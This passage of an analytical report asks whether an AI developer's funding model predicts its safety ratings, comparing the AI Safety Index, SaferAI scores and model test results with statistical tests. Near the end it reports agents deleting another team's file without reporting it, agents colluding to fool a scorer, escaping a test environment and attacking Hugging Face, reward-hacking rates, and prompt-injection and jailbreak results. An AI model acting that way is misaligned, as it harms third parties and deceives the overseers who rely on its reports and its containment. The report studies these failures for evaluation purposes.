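| Summer 2025 | 1.39 | 1.41 | −0.02 | +0.24 | +0.58 | +0.26 |
| Winter 2025 | 1.66 | 1.39 | +0.27 | +0.23 | +0.46 | +0.15 |
| Summer 2026, xAI independent | 1.21 | 1.40 | −0.19 | −0.05 | +0.20 | −0.20 |
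| Summer 2026, xAI a division | 1.32 | 1.21 | +0.11 | +0.61 | +1.14 | +0.95 |

If xAI is counted as an independent lab and all companies are included, the group with the higher average changes in every edition. Much of this movement comes from newcomers rather than from companies becoming more or less careful every six months. DeepSeek joined the independent labs in Summer 2025 with a score of 0.37, which alone was enough to erase their lead. Alibaba Cloud then joined the Big Tech divisions with 0.98 and lowered their average, and Mistral joined the independent labs with 0.33 and lowered theirs.

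Comparing the same six companies in every edition removes this problem. The independent labs' lead is then 0.23, 0.24 and 0.23 in the first three editions. In Summer 2026 it disappears if xAI still counts as an independent lab. xAI's fall accounts for nearly half of that change and Meta's rise for most of the rest. If xAI counts as a division instead, the lead rises to 0.61. Even the steady lead in the first three editions is weak evidence, since only two of the six companies are divisions and their average is low mainly because of Meta.

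Other individual companies affect the result almost as much as xAI does. When xAI is counted as a division, the independent labs lead by 0.11, but removing any one of Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI or Alibaba Cloud puts them behind. Alibaba Cloud scores below the other divisions' average, so removing it raises the divisions' average to 1.327, just above the independent labs' 1.324. When xAI is counted as an independent lab, the divisions lead, and this reverses only if Google DeepMind is removed.

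The median, or middle score, is less sensitive than the average to a few very high or low scores. The divisions have the higher median under both codings, at 1.32 against 0.77 when xAI counts as an independent lab and 1.10 against 0.88 when it counts as a division. So even when the independent labs have the higher average, a typical independent lab scores below a typical division. Anthropic and OpenAI raise the independent labs' average well above their median. The other four independent labs average 0.58, compared with 1.40 for the divisions.

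Knowing whether a company is an independent lab or a Big Tech division barely helps predict its score. Variation can be measured by adding up the squared distances of the scores from the overall average. In Summer 2026, the difference between the two groups accounts for about 1% of this variation if xAI is counted as an independent lab, and about half a percent if it is counted as a division. The rest is variation among companies with the same funding model.

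### American-owned companies only

Comparing all the companies mixes the effects of funding and country. Three of the independent labs are Chinese or French, and all three score below 1. The Future of Life Institute cautioned in its Summer 2025 edition that it grades companies on norms such as self-governance and information sharing, which are much less prominent in Chinese corporate culture. If those norms explain the low scores of Z.ai and DeepSeek, they unfairly lower the independent labs' average. They also lower the divisions' average through Alibaba Cloud, but only since Winter 2025.

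Among American-owned companies, the comparison is between three independent labs (Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI) and two Big Tech developers (Google DeepMind and Meta). The independent labs lead in all four editions of the Index, by 0.20 to 0.58 points. This is the most consistent result in the Index for either version of the funding-model hypothesis, and a reasonable starting point for a reader who favours independent labs.

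The independent labs' lead depends on very few companies, though. Without Anthropic, they trail by 0.20 points in Summer 2026 and by 0.07 in 2024. They stay ahead without Anthropic in the two 2025 editions because OpenAI and xAI together average more than Google DeepMind and Meta. If xAI counts as a division, the independent labs lead by 0.95 points in Summer 2026 even without Anthropic. But OpenAI is then the only independent lab left, so there is no way to tell whether its score reflects its funding or something else about the company.

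### SaferAI's twelve companies

SaferAI rates seven companies that are not in the Index. The table's scores come from *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which reported SaferAI's results before the organisation's July 2026 update.

| Company | Group | Overall | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
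| Anthropic | Independent lab | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | Independent lab | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| G42 | Unclear | 24% | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% |
| Meta | Big Tech division | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | Big Tech division | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| Microsoft | Big Tech division | 18% | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% |
| Amazon | Big Tech division | 18% | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% |
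| xAI | Independent lab when scored | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | Big Tech division | 16% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% |
| Magic | Independent lab | 11% | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% |
| Naver | Big Tech division | 10% | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% |
| Cohere | Independent lab | 8% | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% |

Most of the extra companies are easy to classify. Magic, an American start-up that builds coding models, and Cohere, a Canadian developer that sells to businesses, count as independent labs because they depend on investors. Microsoft, Amazon, the chip maker NVIDIA and the South Korean search company Naver count as Big Tech because they can pay for their models with money from their other businesses. xAI released the framework that SaferAI scored in August 2025, six months before SpaceX bought the company, so it counts as an independent lab here.

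G42 doesn't fit either definition well, because it is a group with several businesses and state-linked investors. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which is a good reason to leave G42 out of the main comparison.

Without G42, the five independent labs average 20.4% and the six divisions average 17.2%, a gap of 3.2 percentage points. Counting G42 as an independent lab widens the gap to 3.8 points, and counting it as a division narrows it to 2.3. Counting xAI as a division, which the timing does not support, would widen it to 4.5. The independent labs lead however G42 and xAI are classified, so this result is firmer than any the Index gives for all nine companies.

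But the lead depends on the same two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI. Without Anthropic, the independent labs' average falls to 17.0%, just behind the divisions. Excluding only OpenAI leaves them ahead by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Without either, the remaining labs (xAI, Magic and Cohere) average 11.7%, well below the divisions. Anthropic again scores highest and Cohere lowest, and every division scores between 10% and 21%.

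SaferAI's ratings also differ more within the groups than between them. Funding model accounts for about 4% of the variation among the eleven companies, compared with 1% for the Index by the same measure.

### Governance

If independent labs can set their own checks on power, any advantage they have should be clearest in governance. Both raters grade governance separately, and neither finds an advantage that all the independent labs share.

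In the Summer 2026 Index, Anthropic gets a B for Governance & Accountability, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C-, Meta a D+ and Alibaba Cloud a D-. Z.ai, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral all get an F. All three undisputed divisions pass, but only two of the five undisputed independent labs do.

SaferAI's governance scores look similar. Anthropic scores highest of the twelve companies, at 49%, and Stelling and colleagues credit it as the only one to document something like an executive risk officer, a senior manager who oversees risk. OpenAI scores 35%. The other independent labs score 16%, 10% and 7%, and four of the six Big Tech divisions score higher than all three. The other two divisions, Google DeepMind and Meta, score lowest of the six, at 12% and 15%, so a study limited to the Index's companies makes Big Tech governance look worse than SaferAI's wider list does.

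The two leaders, Anthropic and OpenAI, probably benefit directly from their legal form. They are the only companies in the Index that are public benefit corporations today. In its Winter 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute reported that reviewers considered this form better than an ordinary for-profit company, although OpenAI's new structure had drawn criticism. A division could hardly adopt it without its parent's consent, which gives the argument some support. But four other independent labs (three if xAI is now a division) had the same freedom and did not earn a passing grade.

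A year earlier, in Summer 2025, independent labs had higher governance grades than Big Tech divisions, as the argument predicts. Every independent lab had at least a D+, while Google DeepMind had a D and Meta a D-. But by Winter 2025, Google DeepMind had a higher governance grade than xAI, Z.ai and DeepSeek. Either the reviewers' new evidence or a change in the domain's definition could explain the shift. In Summer 2025, the domain included an indicator on lobbying over AI safety rules, which the institute later moved to Information Sharing in a broader form.

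### Could luck produce gaps this large?

With so few companies, the two groups' average scores would almost always differ, even if funding made no difference. A permutation test checks whether the observed gap is unusual. It assumes that the labels "independent lab" and "Big Tech division" are unrelated to the scores, so that any other assignment of the labels was equally likely. The test keeps the scores fixed, reassigns the labels in every possible way, and calculates the gap each time. The p-value is the share of these assignments with a gap at least as large as the real one. A small p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce such a gap.

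The five American-owned companies make a good example because the whole test fits in a short table. If xAI counts as a division, the two independent labs are Anthropic and OpenAI. The table shows the Summer 2026 gap for each of the ten ways to choose two companies out of five.

| The two companies with the "independent" label | Their average | Average of the other three | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic and OpenAI (the real labels)** | 2.47 | 1.33 | **+1.14** |
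| Anthropic and Google DeepMind | 2.34 | 1.42 | +0.92 |
| OpenAI and Google DeepMind | 2.15 | 1.54 | +0.60 |
| Anthropic and Meta | 1.99 | 1.65 | +0.34 |
| OpenAI and Meta | 1.80 | 1.77 | +0.03 |
| Google DeepMind and Meta | 1.67 | 1.86 | −0.20 |
| Anthropic and xAI | 1.66 | 1.87 | −0.22 |
| OpenAI and xAI | 1.47 | 2.00 | −0.53 |
| Google DeepMind and xAI | 1.33 | 2.09 | −0.76 |
| Meta and xAI | 0.99 | 2.32 | −1.33 |

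Both independent labs, Anthropic and OpenAI, score higher than all three Big Tech divisions. None of the other nine ways to label two of the five companies as independent gives as large a lead, so the one-sided p-value, which counts only gaps in favour of independent labs, is 1 in 10. Researchers usually want a p-value below 1 in 20 before they treat a result as more than luck. With five companies split this way, the test could not give a value below 1 in 10 even if Anthropic and OpenAI had perfect scores and the others had zero.

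A two-sided test, which counts large gaps in either direction, is fairer here because people have argued for both versions of the funding-model hypothesis. The last row of the table has a gap of 1.33 points in the opposite direction, so the two-sided p-value is 2 in 10.

The same table covers the other coding, which counts xAI as an independent lab. The three independent labs then lead Google DeepMind and Meta by 0.20. Five of the ten rows have a gap at least that large in the same direction, so changing xAI's label raises the p-value from the lowest possible with five companies to 1 in 2.

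A more demanding test, using the full Index, shows that chance could easily produce the gap between the two groups, whether xAI counts as an independent lab or a division. If xAI is an independent lab, the three divisions lead. Of the 84 ways to choose three of the nine companies, 30 give the chosen three at least as large a lead (p = 0.36). If xAI is a division, the independent labs lead by 0.11. Of the 126 ways to choose four divisions, 57 give the remaining five companies at least that lead (p = 0.45).

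Excluding G42, SaferAI rates eleven companies, five of which are independent labs. There are 462 ways to label five of the eleven as independent, and on the published scores, 121 of them give the independent group a lead at least as large as the real one (p = 0.26). Putting both Anthropic and OpenAI in that group is usually enough to produce such a lead, as happens in 81 of the 84 labellings that do so.

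These p-values don't show that funding has no effect. With the Summer 2026 scores and xAI counted as an independent lab, one group would have to lead by about a full point, the distance from a D to a C, before fewer than 1 in 20 relabellings produced a gap that large. If funding changed a typical score by half a point, this test would probably miss it. A small p-value could make chance an unlikely explanation for a gap, but a confounder could still have produced it, because companies were not randomly assigned their funding models.

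The clean split in governance grades in Summer 2025 comes from one of many possible comparisons, so it could have arisen by chance. Tested alone, it has a p-value just under 1 in 20, because there are 21 ways to pick two divisions from seven companies and only one picks the two with the lowest governance grades. But the Index has six domains and four editions, which makes 24 comparisons of this kind, and one such result among 24 isn't surprising. The perfect separation among the five American-owned companies calls for the same caution, because it appears with one coding of xAI, in one edition, after leaving out four companies.

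### Why four editions are not four tests

The American-owned independent labs have led in all four editions, but these results shouldn't be counted as four separate pieces of evidence. The editions mostly grade the same companies on the same things, so a company that did well in one is very likely to do well in the next. The probability of leading all four by chance is therefore higher than the 1 in 16 it would be if each edition were a separate coin toss.

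The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 edition overlaps heavily with earlier ones. Only two indicators and one reviewer were new. Four of the other six reviewers, Krueger, Maharaj, Revanur and Russell, have served on the panel for every edition. Many facts about the companies also carry over. For example, Anthropic was already a public benefit corporation in 2024, so reviewers who credit it for this in each edition are crediting the same fact again.

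The scores in the two editions are also similar. Between Winter 2025 and Summer 2026, Anthropic's score changed by 0.01, OpenAI's by 0.03 and Google DeepMind's by 0.07. Across the eight companies in both editions, the correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.96, where 1 would mean that one set predicts the other perfectly. The institute deliberately keeps its indicators stable so that readers can follow each company over time. As a result, a second edition adds little new evidence about whether funding matters.

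A better way to use all four editions is to average each company's scores and run one test on the averages, so that each company counts once. Six companies have scores in every edition. If xAI is counted as an independent lab, which it was for all but the last few months of the period, the four independent labs average 1.60 and the two Big Tech divisions average 1.44. Of the 15 ways to label two of the six companies as divisions, 6 give the independent labs at least as large a lead, so the p-value is 0.40. The December 2024 scores alone give the same p-value.

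## Do other ratings of the same companies agree?

Raters agree that Anthropic and OpenAI are ahead, but they agree much less about the companies below them. Anthropic and OpenAI take the top two places in the AI Safety Index and in SaferAI's ratings, and their models did best in two recent tests of model behaviour. Raters disagree about Google DeepMind and Meta, the only two American divisions in the Index whose classification nobody disputes. SaferAI scores them almost equally, with Meta at 21% and Google DeepMind at 20%. AI Lab Watch, which also scores companies' safety work, gives Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. The Index also puts Google DeepMind well ahead of Meta.

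### How Meta edges past Google DeepMind

The most likely reason is that the ratings use different evidence. Stelling and colleagues write that the Index and AI Lab Watch cover many safety practices besides frameworks, so both can credit Google DeepMind for work that SaferAI leaves out.

Meta's lead is also tiny, and it depends on how SaferAI weights its four dimensions. Meta scores higher on risk analysis (27% to 21%) and slightly higher on identification and governance. Google DeepMind scores higher on risk treatment (27% to 20%). If treatment counted double, Google DeepMind would lead by just under a point.

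The gap between the two divisions' scores matters more than their order, which doesn't affect their average. On SaferAI's numbers, Google DeepMind and Meta look like the same kind of company, with an average of 20.5%. On AI Lab Watch's numbers, one scores four times as high as the other, so their average of 12.5% isn't close to either score.

The Index is closer to AI Lab Watch here. Google DeepMind leads Meta by 0.69 points in the Summer 2026 edition, more than twice the largest gap between independent labs and divisions in any edition when all companies are included. With so few divisions, people can cite Google DeepMind as evidence that a rich parent makes a developer careful, or Meta as evidence of the opposite. More ratings of the same two companies won't settle the question without more divisions to compare.

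### Putting a number on the agreement

A rank correlation measures how similarly two raters order the same companies, from 1 for identical orders to −1 for reversed ones. It ignores the scores, so it works even when one rater uses percentages and the other uses grade points. SaferAI and the Index both rate five of the companies, and the table gives each company's place among those five.

| Company | SaferAI | Index, Winter 2025 | Index, Summer 2026 |
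|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Meta | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Google DeepMind | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| xAI | 5 | 4 | 5 |

The usual version, Spearman's, takes the difference *d* between a company's two places, squares it, and adds up the squares for all *n* companies:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

SaferAI and the Summer 2026 Index rank the five companies in the same order, except that Meta and Google DeepMind swap places. The squared differences in rank add up to 2, so the rank correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. Five of the 120 possible orders would match SaferAI's at least this well, so a random order would agree this closely about 4% of the time.

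That is strong agreement for five companies, but the ratings compared are from different times. SaferAI's scores date from 2025, so the Winter 2025 Index is a fairer comparison. Meta ranked last of the five in that edition, behind xAI, and the correlation drops to 0.7. Random rankings would agree at least that closely about 12% of the time.

Nearly all of the agreement between SaferAI and the Index panel is about Anthropic and OpenAI. Among the other three companies, the correlation between SaferAI's ratings and the Index's is 0.5 for the summer edition and −0.5 for the winter one. Three companies are far too few for either number to be reliable, but together the numbers give no reason to think that the two raters agree about the rest of the field.

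### Borrowed evidence

The three ratings agree in part because the Index panel uses some material that SaferAI and AI Lab Watch supplied. If SaferAI's staff overlooked a passage in Meta's framework, the Index reviewers could easily have overlooked it too. The three ratings therefore shouldn't be counted as three independent judgments in Anthropic's favor.

The material borrowed from SaferAI went into the Safety Frameworks domain, which makes up a sixth of each overall score. OpenAI leads Google DeepMind by 0.27 points overall in Summer 2026. Removing the domain would erase that lead only if OpenAI had scored about 1.6 points higher than Google DeepMind there, roughly the difference between a B+ and a C-. Erasing Google DeepMind's lead over Meta in the same way would require a 4.1-point gap in that domain, and the scale's maximum is 4.3.

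Also removing the domain that uses AI Lab Watch's record makes it easier for Google DeepMind to overtake OpenAI. A lead of about 0.8 points in each of the two removed domains would account for OpenAI's whole advantage. That is possible, though the panel had other evidence in both domains.

Even raters that don't consult each other read many of the same public documents. SaferAI and the Index panel, for example, both give Anthropic credit for its framework. A company that writes well about safety will probably impress everyone who grades its writing, so another rating based on that writing adds little information.

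### Promises to the White House

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) starts from eight voluntary commitments that companies made to the US government, rather than from a list written by a safety group. Fifteen companies made the commitments in 2023, and Apple joined them in July 2024. The commitments include testing their models for dangerous abilities, protecting their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), labeling AI-generated content and reporting publicly on what their models can and can't do.

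The researchers turned these promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company advances AI safety research. Their method draws on the 2023 *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, a scoring project that also used yes-or-no indicators. They scored an indicator as a yes only if they had a public document from the company itself, available by the end of 2024. They didn't use leaks or press reports, and they scored the indicator as zero if they found no suitable document.

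OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple came last with 13%, or 4 indicators. The average was 53%. The six companies that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most capable models, took the top six places, and each scored at least 60%. The other ten averaged at most about 47%.

Wang and colleagues didn't sort the companies by funding, but the split is fairly easy to make.

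| Group | In the top six | Below the top six |
|---|---|---|
| Independent labs | OpenAI, Anthropic | Cohere, Inflection, Scale AI, Stability AI |
| Big Tech | Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon | Adobe, Apple, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce |

Two of the six independent labs and four of the ten larger companies ranked in the top six. If funding were unrelated to rank, we'd expect 2.25 independent labs in the top six, and two is the closest whole number. Scale AI and Palantir are hard to classify because neither is mainly known for building models, but reclassifying or excluding them doesn't produce a pattern.

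Eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero on the commitment to protect model weights. The other five were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. That is two of the six independent labs and three of the ten larger companies, so there is again almost no difference between the groups. Wang and colleagues concede that some companies may have good reasons to keep quiet about their security, and that the commitment makes little sense for those that barely develop models.

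The study's ratings agree with SaferAI's on one point. Eight companies appear in both, and both place Nvidia and Cohere below the other six. There are 28 possible bottom pairs among eight companies, so the match probably isn't luck. It has little to do with funding, because Nvidia is a giant chip maker and Cohere is a start-up. Membership of the Frontier Model Forum fits the order much better, which suggests that being at the frontier might matter more than the source of funding.

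The scores themselves, however, differ widely. Meta gets at least 60% here, 21% from SaferAI and 5% from AI Lab Watch. A yes-or-no indicator favors a company that does a little of everything, because it can give the same point for a modest effort as for a huge one. SaferAI would give the modest effort a lower score. The percentages are therefore hard to interpret without knowing what a company had to do to earn them.

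### Do better-rated companies build better-behaved models?

Tests of models are a more independent check, because a company can't pass them by publishing a good policy. If Anthropic and OpenAI lead only because they publish good policies, their models should behave no better than other companies' models.

In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI tested the safeguards of four models under identical conditions to find out how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with a chemical, biological or cyber attack. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5 each broke for under $300.

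If xAI counts as a division, both independent labs did better than both divisions, although picking two winners at random from four companies would give that result one time in six. The result also fits poorly with the idea that having a rich parent company makes a lab more cautious. FAR.AI published a proposed minimum standard with the results, made up entirely of defences that developers already use in their own products, and Google could surely afford them.

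The security company Gray Swan has tested far more models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched on 1 December, covers 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. One benchmark measures reward hacking, which means cheating on a task, for example by tampering with the program that scores it. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

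Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 such scenarios, and the seven that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. The table shows the five developers that have reported results and are also in the AI Safety Index, ordered by their Summer 2026 Index scores.

| Developer | Group | Lowest reported cheating rate | Highest reported cheating rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Independent lab | 4.1% | 14.1% |
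| OpenAI | Independent lab | 0.8% | Under 8% |
| Google DeepMind | Big Tech division | 8.0% | 62.8% |
| Z.ai | Independent lab | Between 16.6% and 44.1% | Between 16.6% and 44.1% |
| xAI | Disputed | 50.9% | 50.9% |

Ranking each company by its best model gives nearly the same order as the Index, with only Anthropic and OpenAI swapped (rank correlation 0.9). This is better evidence than the agreement between SaferAI and the Index, because the Index team stopped collecting evidence in June and many of these models came out in November, so the panel can't have been grading the same facts.

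But judging each company by its worst model lowers the correlation to 0.6, because Google DeepMind falls from third to last. Its Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs and its Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, although the same parent company funded both. That difference is much larger than the one between the best models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI, so a study that used one model per company could reach very different conclusions about divisions depending on which models were chosen.

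The results are also imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated 4.1% of the time, but the plausible range runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, and the upper end is nearly as high as Gemini 4 Neon's score. OpenAI's first place is also surprising given what happened in July. Faisal recounts that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to stay isolated during a cybersecurity test exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to fool the scorer. OpenAI's agents also escaped the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 0.8%, came out in November, so OpenAI may have fixed many problems by then, or the scenarios may not elicit cheating the way the July test did.

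Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, although it says it pays for the public ones itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest. Zico Kolter, its co-founder and chief scientist, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. These ties don't show that the results are wrong, but readers should know about them when OpenAI comes first.

### Other tests give other orders

Google DeepMind does much better at resisting indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads while working. Gray Swan measured the chance that at least one of 15 different attacks would succeed. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon, the two best results, with Claude models just behind. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst, at 94.3%,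 even though Nvidia collaborates with Gray Swan on new benchmarks. Big Tech therefore has both the strongest and the weakest model on this test.

OpenAI again does better than Google DeepMind at preventing misuse. Single attempts to get help with chemical weapons succeeded 1.4% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% of the time against Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, the figures were 2.9% and 6.2%. These rates are all low, but Gray Swan also found that safeguards weaken when an attacker keeps trying.

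Model tests omit much of what the Index panel considers. Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, pointed out that Anthropic led five of the six domains in the same edition in which reviewers criticised its "questionable military engagements". A test of whether Claude cheats on coding tasks has no bearing on whether Anthropic should sell it to an army. Any agreement between company ratings and model tests therefore covers a fairly narrow part of safety.

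Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced another ranking, the Safety Index, on the same day that Gray Swan launched its own. The index combines five tests of how models respond to harmful and harmless requests. The score is a weighted average of how often a model refuses harmful requests and how often it answers harmless ones, with more weight on refusals. Harmless requests are included so that a model loses points if it refuses everything. The firm left out bias, manipulation and privacy for now because the right response in those areas depends more on judgement or context.

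Artificial Analysis tests closed and open-weight models differently, which matters for any comparison by funding. It tests closed models through the developer's own service, with whatever protections the developer has added. It runs open-weight models on its own machines without safety classifiers, the separate programs that screen requests and answers. This sensibly imitates an attacker, who can download an open model and leave out the screening. But Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral are all independent labs that release open-weight models, so the rule could lower the independent labs' average because of how those companies release their models, regardless of their funding.

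A ranking of only open-weight models avoids that problem. Arena, the platform whose user votes helped the Future of Life Institute choose companies for its Index, published one on 3 December. According to 凤凰网's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), Arena took 735 dangerous requests, covering cyberattacks, fraud and invasions of privacy, from 180,000 real conversations. It gave each request five times to each of 15 models in an environment cut off from the internet, and used other models to judge whether the tested models had helped.

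On average, the models complied with about 15% of attempts, and 28.8% of requests succeeded at least once in five tries. Models that began by using a tool complied 26.9% of the time, compared with 2.1% for those that began with a written reply.

Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small did best, complying in 3.6% of runs, followed by Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro at 8.4%. MiniMax's M3.1 Flash did worst at 44.2%, about twelve times the rate of Inkling 2 Small. The rates differ this much even though all three companies release their models' weights and depend on investors and customers rather than a parent company. None of the three is in the AI Safety Index.

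Kimi K3.1 Pro also did badly on Gray Swan's prompt injection test, where the chance of a successful attack within 15 attempts was 64.7%, the second-worst result that InternetUA reports. The model is good at refusing users who openly ask for something dangerous, but bad at detecting instructions hidden in a document. A researcher could therefore classify Moonshot as a careful independent lab or a careless one, depending on which test they used.

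## Could founding culture, country or frontier position explain the scores instead?

Founding culture, country, position at the frontier and answering the Index's survey all fit the Summer 2026 scores far better than funding does. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind hold the top three places, although the first two have no parent company and Google owns the third. All three had founders who wanted to make advanced AI safe or good for everyone. But all three are also American-owned and close to the frontier, and all three answered the survey, so nine scores aren't enough to tell which of these factors matters.

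### How the nine developers started

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, two years after Legg wrote a doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence. Their main early investor, Peter Thiel, said in a 2009 talk that his biggest fear was that the Singularity, the point at which machines overtake people, would take too long to arrive. According to the article *DeepMind and Google*, Thiel supplied £1.4 million of the £2 million DeepMind raised.

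Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for $600 million. Hassabis had spent much of 2013 negotiating terms that would keep DeepMind a separate entity, and he turned down a higher offer from Meta (Fortune, 2026). Turner, a former Google DeepMind scientist, quotes Hassabis in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* as saying that the agreement also ruled out military and intelligence uses of DeepMind's technology.

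The sale alarmed Elon Musk so much that he started a rival, OpenAI, with Sam Altman, according to Fortune. OpenAI (2015) launched that December as a nonprofit "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", with Altman and Musk as co-chairs. Donors, including Thiel and Amazon's cloud business, had pledged $1 billion. OpenAI later promised in its charter to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that shared its values and was close to building artificial general intelligence.

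OpenAI's launch statement also shows why a company's current website is a poor record of its founding culture. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced the statement on the Future of Life Institute's site the day it came out. In that copy, OpenAI wants AI to be as broadly and evenly distributed "as is possible safely". On OpenAI's own page, the phrase now ends at "as possible", and the page contains no form of the word "safe".

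Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. The Future of Life Institute quotes the company's legal purpose as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of ...".

Fear of DeepMind's new owner, Google, led to the founding of OpenAI, and people who left OpenAI started Anthropic, so the three companies are not separate examples of a safety mission. If a habit spread among them, such as writing long policies about dangerous models, it could have raised all three scores.

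Most of the other developers had more ordinary beginnings. Meta, already an established social media company, opened its AI research lab in 2013 under Yann LeCun, who thought fears of human extinction from AI were misplaced. Alibaba started its cloud business in 2009 to supply computing power. Z.ai grew out of a laboratory at Tsinghua University in Beijing in 2019. Researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded Mistral in 2023, and Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek the same year.

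The Future of Life Institute lists the legal structure of each of these five simply as "for-profit company". That is weak evidence about their founders, who could have cared about safety without writing it into a charter.

### Safety mission and funding together

The next table sorts the nine developers by founding mission as well as funding, using their Summer 2026 scores. It treats xAI as an independent lab without a safety mission, though people could dispute both labels.

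| | Independent labs | Big Tech divisions |
|---|---|---|
| **Safety mission at founding** | **2.47** (Anthropic 2.66, OpenAI 2.28) | **2.01** (Google DeepMind) |
| **No safety mission at founding** | **0.58** (Z.ai 0.88, xAI 0.65, DeepSeek 0.47, Mistral 0.33) | **1.10** (Meta 1.32, Alibaba Cloud 0.87) |

Among independent labs, those with a safety mission score about 1.9 points higher than those without one. Among divisions, the difference is about 0.9 points. Funding makes a smaller difference. Independent labs score 0.46 points higher than divisions among developers with a safety mission, but about half a point lower among the rest.

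Founders' attitudes to safety may matter more at independent labs. Founders who care about safety can build the whole company around it, but if they don't care, there are no parent company lawyers to insist on it. A large parent company might keep its division closer to the middle in either case. SaferAI's ratings are consistent with this, since the independent labs' scores are more spread out than the divisions' scores.

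The table contains very little evidence for this idea, though. Its top row compares two companies with one. In the bottom row, much of the divisions' lead comes from Meta, since Alibaba Cloud scores 0.01 less than Z.ai.

### Where does xAI belong?

xAI has a reasonable claim to the safety-mission row. Musk had already helped to found OpenAI. According to the Future of Life Institute, xAI became a benefit corporation in April 2023, a month after its incorporation in Nevada, with the stated purpose of creating "a material positive impact on society and the environment". Musk also personally supported SB 1047, a proposed AI safety law in California.

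xAI, by contrast, gave up its benefit status in May 2024, and the institute finds no evidence that it has a meaningful safety team. But both facts date from after the founding, and the second is part of what the panel graded. A bottom row made up of companies chosen for their poor safety practice is certain to score badly.

Moving xAI to the top row removes the independent labs' lead there, so divisions now lead in both rows. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI average 1.86, which is 0.15 below Google DeepMind. The independent labs left in the bottom row average 0.56, still about half a point below Meta and Alibaba Cloud.

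Counting xAI as a division with a safety mission has the opposite effect on the top row. Google DeepMind and xAI average 1.33, and Anthropic and OpenAI lead them by 1.14.

Adding any of the four lower-scoring independent labs to the top row would eliminate the independent labs' lead there. A third independent lab would need a score of at least 1.09 to keep their average from falling below Google DeepMind's score, and Z.ai, the highest-scoring of the four, has 0.88.

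Z.ai's chief executive, Peng Zhang, signed the October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, but nobody from the corporate leadership of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind did. Signing is a poor test of founding culture, because Z.ai was already six years old by then, but a researcher who used it as the test of a safety mission would put only Z.ai in the top row.

These choices matter because people make them after seeing the scores. Anyone who follows AI knows that Anthropic usually comes first in safety ratings, and that knowledge can affect how they interpret its origins. There are 84 ways to choose three companies from nine, so a random choice would pick the top three about 1% of the time, but that low probability would be stronger evidence if someone had written the labels down in advance.

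How well culture seems to explain the scores depends heavily on the choice of labels. Founding mission accounts for about 85% of the variation among the nine companies if xAI is in the bottom row, and about half if it is in the top row.

A mission is also easy to state, and it can help a company recruit. In its launch statement, OpenAI said of its goal and structure: "We hope this is what matters most to the best in the field." The founders may have been sincere, but they were also trying to recruit researchers whom Google could pay much more.

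### Did culture decide the funding, or did funding change the culture?

Comparing companies within a row adjusts for culture because those companies have similar cultures. Whether this adjustment is appropriate depends on whether the culture or the funding came first.

Culture is a confounder if it shaped both the founders' choice of funder and their safety practice. Hassabis chose Google over a higher bid and spent months negotiating the terms, while OpenAI's founders chose donations because they wanted freedom from financial pressure. In both cases, the founders' aims probably influenced their choice of funding, so it makes sense to adjust for those aims.

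But funding can also affect safety by changing a lab's culture. Suppose a corporation buys a cautious lab and gradually makes it less cautious. Adjusting for the changed culture would then hide a real effect of funding on safety.

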